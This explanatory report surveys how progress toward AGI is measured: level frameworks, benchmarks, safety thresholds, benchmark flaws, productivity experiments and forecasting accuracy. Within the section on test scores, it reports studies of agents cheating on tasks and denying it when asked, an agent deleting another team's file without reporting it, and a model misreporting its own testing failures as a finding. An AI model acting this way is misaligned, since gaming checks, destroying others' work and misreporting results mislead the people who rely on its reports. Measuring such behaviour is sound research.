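Language is the hardest rating to decide. Better reasoning removes one of the experts' main objections to GPT-4o, and GPT-6 Astra has the broad world knowledge that level 4 requires. But level 4 also requires "continuous learning" and good command of languages with little written material. A rater could choose 4 if they count a developer's regular retraining as continuous learning, but would choose 3 if they expect the model to learn from its own conversations.

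### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches the full range of human cognitive abilities. In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed treating AGI as a series of levels. Its scheme, Levels of AGI, rates performance (how well a system does a task) separately from generality (how many tasks it can do). *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares this approach to the standard levels of driving automation.

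A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso system. The general systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent.

A general system must reach the next percentile on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks to move up a level. Suppose it beats 90% of skilled adults on 80 out of 100 tasks, but only 20% of skilled adults on the rest. A rater who thinks 80 tasks are enough would call it Expert, while one who wants 95 would call it Emerging. Adding or removing a few tasks could also change the rating. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that no fixed procedure exists for revising the levels or the choice of tests, and that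 Google DeepMind retains much control over both.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the scheme classes systems only as narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality, which would separate a system that can do ten kinds of office work from one that can do a thousand. The OECD objects that nobody can practically measure whether a system outperforms 100% of people.

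Levels of AGI grades autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from a tool under the user's control, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. The autonomy level describes how people use a system, so a higher level isn't evidence of greater ability.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers suggested a more measurable approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory and social cognition. They would give unpublished tests of each faculty to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of people each system beats.

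A system's grade depends heavily on which people it is compared with. Most adults can't translate Chinese, so even a poor machine translator beats most of them, but reaching the 50th percentile of skilled translators is much harder. Burnell and colleagues have so far published profiles only of imaginary systems. They found large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

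### OpenAI's stages and technology readiness

OpenAI's scheme is less formal. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff five stages on the way to AGI: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators that can help with invention, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI placed itself at the first stage, close to the second.

A system moves up a stage by doing a new kind of task, but the reported descriptions include no tests or required success rates, so raters could easily disagree about where today's models belong. AI has proved famous conjectures, which sounds like the fourth stage, yet agents, which are the third stage, still fail at some ordinary computer tasks. The stages depend on abilities arriving in the same order for all kinds of work, which has not happened.

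Technology readiness levels, which NASA developed for space hardware, track progress from the laboratory to regular use. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. By the middle levels, engineers have tested a prototype in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the finished system has worked successfully in operation. A technology moves up after a successful trial in a more demanding setting, not after a higher test score.

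Raters need to define a technology carefully before assigning it a readiness level. For example, METEO, the Canadian weather-forecast translator, had reached level 9 for forecasts while general machine translation was still a research problem. In 2021, Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo addressed this by giving an AI technology a separate readiness level for each degree of generality. Raters can still disagree about where one degree ends and the next begins. Readiness levels also miss abilities that nobody has put into a product, such as those of models that AI companies have not released.

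### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten equally weighted broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
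| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |

A system earns points for each ability by passing the tasks listed under it, such as recalling a story after a delay. The framework specifies the tasks but not the exact questions, so two raters could choose different tests and get different scores.

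Raters could also disagree about whether aids should count. An agent that keeps notes in files, for example, seems to have long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the ability itself or only a workaround. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so they might give it credit for the notes.

The equal weights are another weakness, because strength in one ability can make up for a complete lack of another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes combining the scores over a range of exponents $p$, which control how far this is possible. If $s_i$ is the share of the available points that a system earns on ability $i$, a combined score of this kind is

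$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. With $p = 0.5$, weak abilities count for more and its score falls to about 49%. As $p$ approaches zero, the score falls to zero, because GPT-5 has no points for memory storage. The right exponent depends on how much a missing ability matters for the job. A model that retains nothing overnight may still be good at calculations, but poor at working with a team over several days.

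The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so the theorems AI proved in 2026 could not raise that part of the score. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialist economic skills and don't present the score as a prediction of how much work AI can automate.

### Regular surveys

Several organisations publish regular surveys that collect evidence about AI without assigning it a maturity level. Stanford HAI has published its AI Index almost every year since 2017. It compiles data on research, test scores, investment, jobs and public opinion, mostly from other organisations. Its breadth makes it useful for following long trends, but its test scores can be out of date. For example, its Video-MMMU scores were well below those companies had already reported.

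The International AI Safety Report is closer to a scientific review. Bengio and a large team of experts assess published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to manage them. Countries at the 2023 AI summit in Britain commissioned it, and the first two editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. According to the report's *Second Key Update* (2025), the advisory panel has members from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The panel gives technical feedback but does not endorse any policy.

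The team added two shorter updates between those editions, one in October 2025 on new capabilities and their implications for risk, and one in November on technical safeguards and risk management. The reason is in the title of a Transformer article about the interim work, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Even with updates, a review of published research can't include what companies keep private.

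The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can see some of that private work because companies give it access to certain models before release. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025, draws on the institute's own tests, which focus on dangerous abilities such as hacking, whether models can act without human control, and how well safeguards hold up. The report therefore has better evidence than the other surveys on a narrower range of subjects, and contains little on topics such as how well AI teaches or translates.

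### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

AI companies grade their models to decide what safeguards each one needs. Anthropic sets capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. A model that reaches a threshold needs tighter security or stricter limits on its use. In 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because of the model's improved knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear subjects.

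Laws have mostly based their thresholds on training compute rather than ability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the EU's threshold as 10<sup>25</sup> operations, above which the law presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Training compute is easier to verify than ability, but it misses gains from better methods and extra inference compute. The paper also argues that both compute and ability thresholds specify what developers should do, but not who should have access to a dangerous ability.

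Safety thresholds can reverse the burden of proof. The OECD moves AI up a level only after it shows an ability reliably, whereas OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. Unreliable abilities can still be dangerous. If an attack works in one attempt out of 20 and the attacker can try 50 times, the chance of at least one success is about 92%. A safety team therefore has to take seriously an ability that fails 95% of the time, even though the OECD would not credit a system with it.

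Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress is based on the speed of improvement, not any one skill. According to Cotra's description of the July 2026 policy, it has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating that research, not faster growth in computing power or other resources.

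Raters can disagree about both conditions. Suppose a model index is rising 24 points a year. If the fastest earlier sustained rate was 12 points a year, the rate has doubled and the first condition holds. But if a rater accepts a shorter burst at 15 points a year as "sustained", progress is only 1.6 times as fast and the condition fails. The cause is even harder to establish, since AI, extra computing power and new training methods can all contribute.

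In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had probably already met it. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic decides when its own threshold applies and has redacted much of the evidence.

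## Do test scores carry over to real work?

Test scores only partly carry over to real work. Agents do best on jobs that resemble the tests, with clear instructions and a result that software can check, and worse on jobs that call for judgement. Part of the mismatch comes from the scores themselves. Leaked answers and cheating inflate them, and faulty questions and weak scaffolds lower them.

### Faulty tests and unequal scaffolds

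SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software issues, has both leaked answers and faulty tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 tasks that its models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them, or about 82, had flaws that could make a correct solution fail. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original human fixes from memory. If 82 tasks are unfair, skill alone should get a model to about 84%, yet Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% two months later. The higher score may have come from correct guesses about what some of the faulty tests required, but it may also have come from memorized answers.

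Epoch AI's 2025 review of OSWorld, the test of ordinary computer tasks, found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. About 15% needed only text commands, and in another 30% an agent could replace much of the clicking with a Python script. Part of the rise in OSWorld scores may therefore come from better coding rather than better use of a screen.

A weak scaffold hides a model's ability, as it did in GPT-4's early results on software bugs, and unequal scaffolds distort comparisons between models. According to MindStudio, an AI software company, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, using an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. OpenAI's launch chart compared this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. Using the adapter is reasonable if OpenAI's products normally preserve reasoning this way, but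 the chart can't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

### How much cheating inflates scores

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the files that held the answers. Cheating inflated individual models' scores as much as fivefold.

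The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four cases the prompt made cheating more common. The 26.1% is a lower limit on ability, since a model that looked up an answer might have been able to work it out anyway. The earlier Meerkat study found cheating in only 3.4% of successful runs, compared with 37.1% here, so one audit is a poor guide to how much cheating inflates scores on another test.

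Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a dependable check either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

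| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

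Gray Swan counts more than tampering with a scorer in these rates, so subtracting them from a benchmark score would not correct it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. That would harm a real company but might not raise a test score. Still, the rates show which models' scores most need an audit. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, so an unaudited comparison of the two could easily mislead.

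### Epoch AI's own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six leading models more directly, on tasks from five categories of work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The models had to find the relevant background and use the right tools, as an employee would.

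Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, with work that met 65% of the requirements on the grading lists. Epoch AI would hand a task over to a model whose work met all of them, but no model did so on any task. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at poorly defined tasks. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. Despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while a human designer drew a simple one.

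A score of 65% doesn't mean that automation is 65% complete, partly because the models may have met the easier requirements. Work is also acceptable only if it meets every requirement, so models could start producing acceptable work quite suddenly after a long, steady rise in scores, as happens on tests that give no partial credit.

Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. The published average therefore leaves out this success.

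### Tasks that call for judgement

METR added judgement to its tests in November 2026, in the same update that put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week. Kinniment and colleagues had models design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A year earlier, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" on this task, but it now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

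News reports make the result sound worse. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. That could be consistent with the result if the bar is lower than the standard for an evaluation METR would run. METR's own wording supports the narrower conclusion that the best model has gone from clearly inadequate to marginal in about a year.

Models also rated philosophical arguments, but less well than people did. Software can't check whether a philosophical argument is good, but researchers can compare a model's ratings with people's. METR (2026) had used a dataset of this kind, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, before the model's release.

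These tests are too few to support a trend line like the one for software. Faisal, reporting on METR's update, notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Matt Putz of METR told *MIT Technology Review* that tasks that rely heavily on judgement are much harder to study and especially to quantify.

The same model can do very well on hard, checkable tasks and poorly on an open-ended one. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a separate research task with a looser goal, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information, mistakes that faster coding would not have corrected.

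### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI tracks how often agents succeed at the work its researchers give them. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), explains that an AI system classifies each session as a success or failure and estimates how long a person would have taken. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that agents working without human intervention finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

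Some of that gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If researchers delegated only these two kinds of tasks, and monitoring rose from 10% to 40% of those tasks, the average success rate would rise from about 30% to 47% even if the agents did not improve.

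The change in which tasks people delegate can also hide progress. OpenAI's September report says researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work. Sorting tasks by length corrects for part of this, but a vague three-hour task is harder than a well-defined one of the same length. Running old and new agents on the same sample of requests would measure improvement fairly.

Requiring agents to succeed without help is also a strict standard. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one correction during a day-long task can still save a researcher most of that day.

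Researchers find the agents useful. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. By October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, although running time doesn't measure the quality of their work. The Rundown AI also reports that interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They attributed the ideas sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development to people, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

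### Are horizons far shorter inside companies?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) uses such data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do at work. He compares task lengths at an 80% success rate. Faisal reports Naam's estimates as about nine minutes inside Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes inside OpenAI.

For the same models, METR's trend implies horizons of roughly six and nine hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long as the companies' own. The horizons in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, are more than 100 times as long as the companies'. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 implies. He blames benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks because software can score them, though he credits METR with working on the problem.

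A rough calculation shows how much depends on the choice of 80%. It places OpenAI's two groups of tasks at their geometric midpoints, 2.83 and 5.66 hours, and draws a logistic curve like METR's through the two success rates. For October, the slope per doubling of task length and the 50% horizon are

$$\beta = \ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 0.46, \qquad h_{50} = 2.83 \times 2^{-0.16/0.46} \approx 2.2 \text{ hours}$$

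The same method gives the other values:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure at 80% matches Naam's. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed, so the apparent rate of progress depends on which horizon is used. Both rows are rough because each curve has only two points, and the 80% values are especially uncertain because they lie far below the task lengths used.

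Naam discusses the objection that some workplace tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for a result that the data can't provide, or a server may fail halfway through. Such failures can happen on tasks of any length, so they lower success rates even on short ones. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon for the rest would be about half an hour instead of 16 minutes. This correction explains only a factor of about two in a 33-fold gap.

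Naam converts his benchmark horizons from Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores rather than using METR's measurements of each model. This is another possible objection to the comparison, but the conversion seems reasonable here. METR's 80% horizons are usually a quarter to a sixth of its 50% horizons, so GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about seven to ten hours, close to the nine hours that Naam's ratio gives. His higher estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models in September is more doubtful.

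Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in Naam's data. Naam says Anthropic has not released data of comparable detail and quality, and he calls its redactions in METR's assessment irresponsible. Anthropic has published a related measure. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But "leading" means completing most of a task under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings, so the figure can't be converted into a time horizon.

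The different human baselines are a more serious problem for Naam's argument. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and in its small experiment such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know its code, METR's 40 hours would correspond to 2.2 to 8 hours at OpenAI. The 50% horizon from OpenAI's data is at the bottom of that range, so most of the gap at 50% could come from how well the person knows the code. OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take, without specifying whether that person knows the code.

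Naam is right that METR's horizon is not the length of job an employee can delegate without checking the work. His evidence against the growth trend is weaker, since OpenAI's own data also show rapid growth at a 50% success rate.

### Do people work faster with AI?

Most workers use AI as an aid, so testing what agents finish alone leaves out much of their value. METR therefore ran experiments on people, including a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took about 20% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. This is a good reason to distrust surveys of productivity.

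The tools in the original trial dated from early 2025, so METR started a larger experiment that August. Developers who returned from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both results were also consistent with no effect. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that the data were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect on developer speed.

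The main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. This probably made the estimated speed-up too low, because the people who expected to gain most were missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which put off others. Time was hard to measure too, because some developers ran several agents at once. METR (2026) adds that developers chose different tasks when they had agents, so the experiment couldn't capture how they normally used agents.

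The meaning of a speed-up also depends on the task. In a May 2026 paper, METR distinguishes AI's effect on people's old tasks, on their new tasks and on the value of their work. Suppose a developer would never spend ten hours building a small dashboard by hand, but builds it in one hour with an agent. That is a tenfold speed-up on the task, but the gain in value is small if the dashboard is worth only slightly more than what the developer would otherwise have done in that hour. METR's survey of technical workers covered value, but it relies on their own estimates.

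A newer design avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving everyone an AI model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. All had eight hours of active working time to reduce the running time of a script that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

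This is good evidence that the newer model helped more on this task, but it doesn't measure the benefit of AI over no AI. The task also had a clear, measurable goal, which suits agents. Nobody knows whether Fable 5 would have the same advantage when people have to decide which script is worth improving.

### From code that passes tests to software that people use

Automatic tests leave out much of what makes code acceptable. METR asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. Some changes were poorly written or ignored a project's conventions. A benchmark pass rate therefore overstates how much code a project could use as it stands. The result doesn't show that the agents were unable to write acceptable code, because they had no chance to revise their work after a review,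 as a human contributor normally would.

Accepted code still has to become a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

One plausible reason is that coding is only part of making a release. A rise of 180% means 2.8 times as much coding. If coding used to take a share $f$ of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, output grows by a factor of

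$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/2.8}$$

With $f$ = 0.36, this is 1.3, the same as the measured rise in releases. A further tenfold increase in coding speed would raise the total to only about 1.5 times the original, because people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and test the product with users. Programmers may also have used the extra code for minor features or experiments that were never released.

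Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. The evidence from Epoch AI and METR supports the claim that there is a gap, and the software data fit the argument about organisations. It is harder to establish whether the gap is growing. METR's rating for evaluation design improved within a year, and no test of open-ended work has yet run long enough to compare the rate of progress on it with that in coding.

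## How accurate have forecasts of arrival been?

Forecasters have predicted benchmark scores a year ahead fairly well, but have done worse on milestones several years away and on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Most expected mathematical ability to arrive later than it did, several overestimated coding progress in 2025, and some then underestimated progress in 2026.

### Forecasts and results

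These forecasts were precise enough to check:

| Forecaster | Date | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid forecasters | August 2021 | Best score on the MATH benchmark by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Paul Christiano | February 2022 | Will AI win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 8% chance | Yes, July 2025 |
| 421 survey respondents | Around the end of 2024 | Best SWE-bench Verified score by the end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
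| Same survey | Same date | Best score on Cybench, a hacking test, by the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Same survey | Same date | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | Share of code that AI writes within three to six months | 90% | Probably missed |
| AI 2027 scenario | April 2025 | Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
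| Ryan Greenblatt | August 2025 | Doubling time of METR's horizons over the next two years | 170 days | About 110 days so far |
| Ajeya Cotra | January 2026 | Longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by November |
| Ajeya Cotra | January 2026 | Best ECI score at the end of 2026 | 169 | 169 by October |

The yearly State of AI Report has a longer record. It graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a 48% hit rate, which would be good only if the predictions were bold.

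### Mathematics came early

MATH is a set of competition problems for secondary-school students. In August 2021, when the best model scored about 7%, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict future scores. Their median forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 forecast surprisingly bold, but Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, about three years early. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) acknowledged that progress had been much faster than predicted.

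Steinhardt's own forecasts for the following year were much better. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the June 2023 MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile.

The Olympiad forecast is harder to judge. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Events with an 8% chance should happen about one time in 12, so this result alone doesn't show that Christiano judged badly. The result was at least twice as likely under Yudkowsky's forecast, which is slight evidence in his favour.

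Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of bias. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, to forecast several future results. When the institute checked the forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had expected slower progress than occurred, though the experts did better than the superforecasters. The superforecasters had given Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, and both groups had underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU.

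### Coding came late in 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for such AI, but their median dates were later. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

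The survey respondents also overestimated scores on this benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that some expected scores to rise quickly because those on other tests had done so once they left the bottom of the scale. The faulty tasks that OpenAI later found may have held scores down. On FrontierMath, the respondents' median forecast of 40% was almost exactly right.

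Respondents did worse on revenue. Many multiplied the latest figure by two or three, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year. The starting figure in the survey was also outdated, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, compared with the actual $30.4 billion. Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected this later. A good one-year record is therefore weak evidence for a forecaster's longer-range views.

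Amodei's forecast was hard to judge because the question was vague. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, judged in late 2025 that AI was not yet writing 90% of code, though he called the matter complicated. He also argued that the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of productivity. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he noted that AI probably wrote most of Anthropic's code, while its staff reported working only 20 to 40% faster.

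The same article examines Anthropic's forecast that AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt gave this a 6% chance. He proposed counting the forecast as false if, by July 2027, AI clearly can't automate AI research, most remote scientific work or most remote office jobs.

### Changing course too late, or too far?

Greenblatt had thought it plausible that horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he judged that year's progress to be somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate. He estimated that horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025 and expected them to double about every 170 days from then on. He also lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029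 from 25% to 15%.

Stronger models followed within months. By spring 2026, Greenblatt put the 2025 doubling time at about three and a half months and his probability for the same milestone at just under 30%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) identifies his main mistake as underestimating horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected them to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought they were about 20 times as long. An agent can write its own tests for such tasks and keep correcting its mistakes.

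Cotra revised her forecast even faster. In January 2026, her median forecast for the year-end time horizon was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours with ten months left in the year, so she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's figure of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra falls between her two forecasts. Her second guess could still be right, because the year is not over and METR's new task suite is harder than the one she had in mind.

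Her January median was also closer than it looks. The gap between 24 and 40 hours is 0.74 doublings, or under four ECI points at Epoch AI's rough rate of five points per doubling. That is about equal to the index's margin of error. Her ECI forecast was right, though models reached that level more than two months early.

Cotra also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By summer she thought the prediction had clearly failed, but in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she found the case more ambiguous.

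### Two grades for AI 2027

The AI Futures Project grades its AI 2027 scenario by pace, meaning how fast real progress is compared with the scenario. If the scenario allows 12 months for a change that takes 16, the pace is 75%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

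These grades are not directly comparable because the August grade leaves out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. These omissions may explain some of the improvement.

How accurate the scenario looks also depends on the measure used. In February, time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the scenario's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error. Naam's estimates of horizons inside companies would put actual progress much further behind the scenario. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The group counts its mid-2026 story about China as a miss, because it saw no sign that the government had merged the country's AI projects.

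### Extrapolating trends and asking researchers

Extrapolation works well while the trend holds, but forecasters have to choose which part of the past to extend. When Cotra made her forecast, the best horizon was about five hours. Extending METR's January trends for models since 2019, 2023 and 2024 by a year gives about 18, 34 and 86 hours. The later estimate of 40 hours is closest to the trend since 2023, but forecasters could not have known in January which trend would come closest.

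Extrapolation also misses gains from new techniques. Minerva, for example, combined extra training on mathematical text with step-by-step working and majority voting. Near the top of a benchmark, forecasts can instead be too high, because faulty questions or a few hard tasks can stop a rise that looked steady.

Experts who answer surveys can take such things into account, but their answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable.

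| Survey | Respondents | Every task | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' forecast of when AI will be able to do every task barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. Their dates for 32 specific tasks moved only about one year earlier on average. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, so researchers may have been reacting to a prominent product as well as to technical progress.

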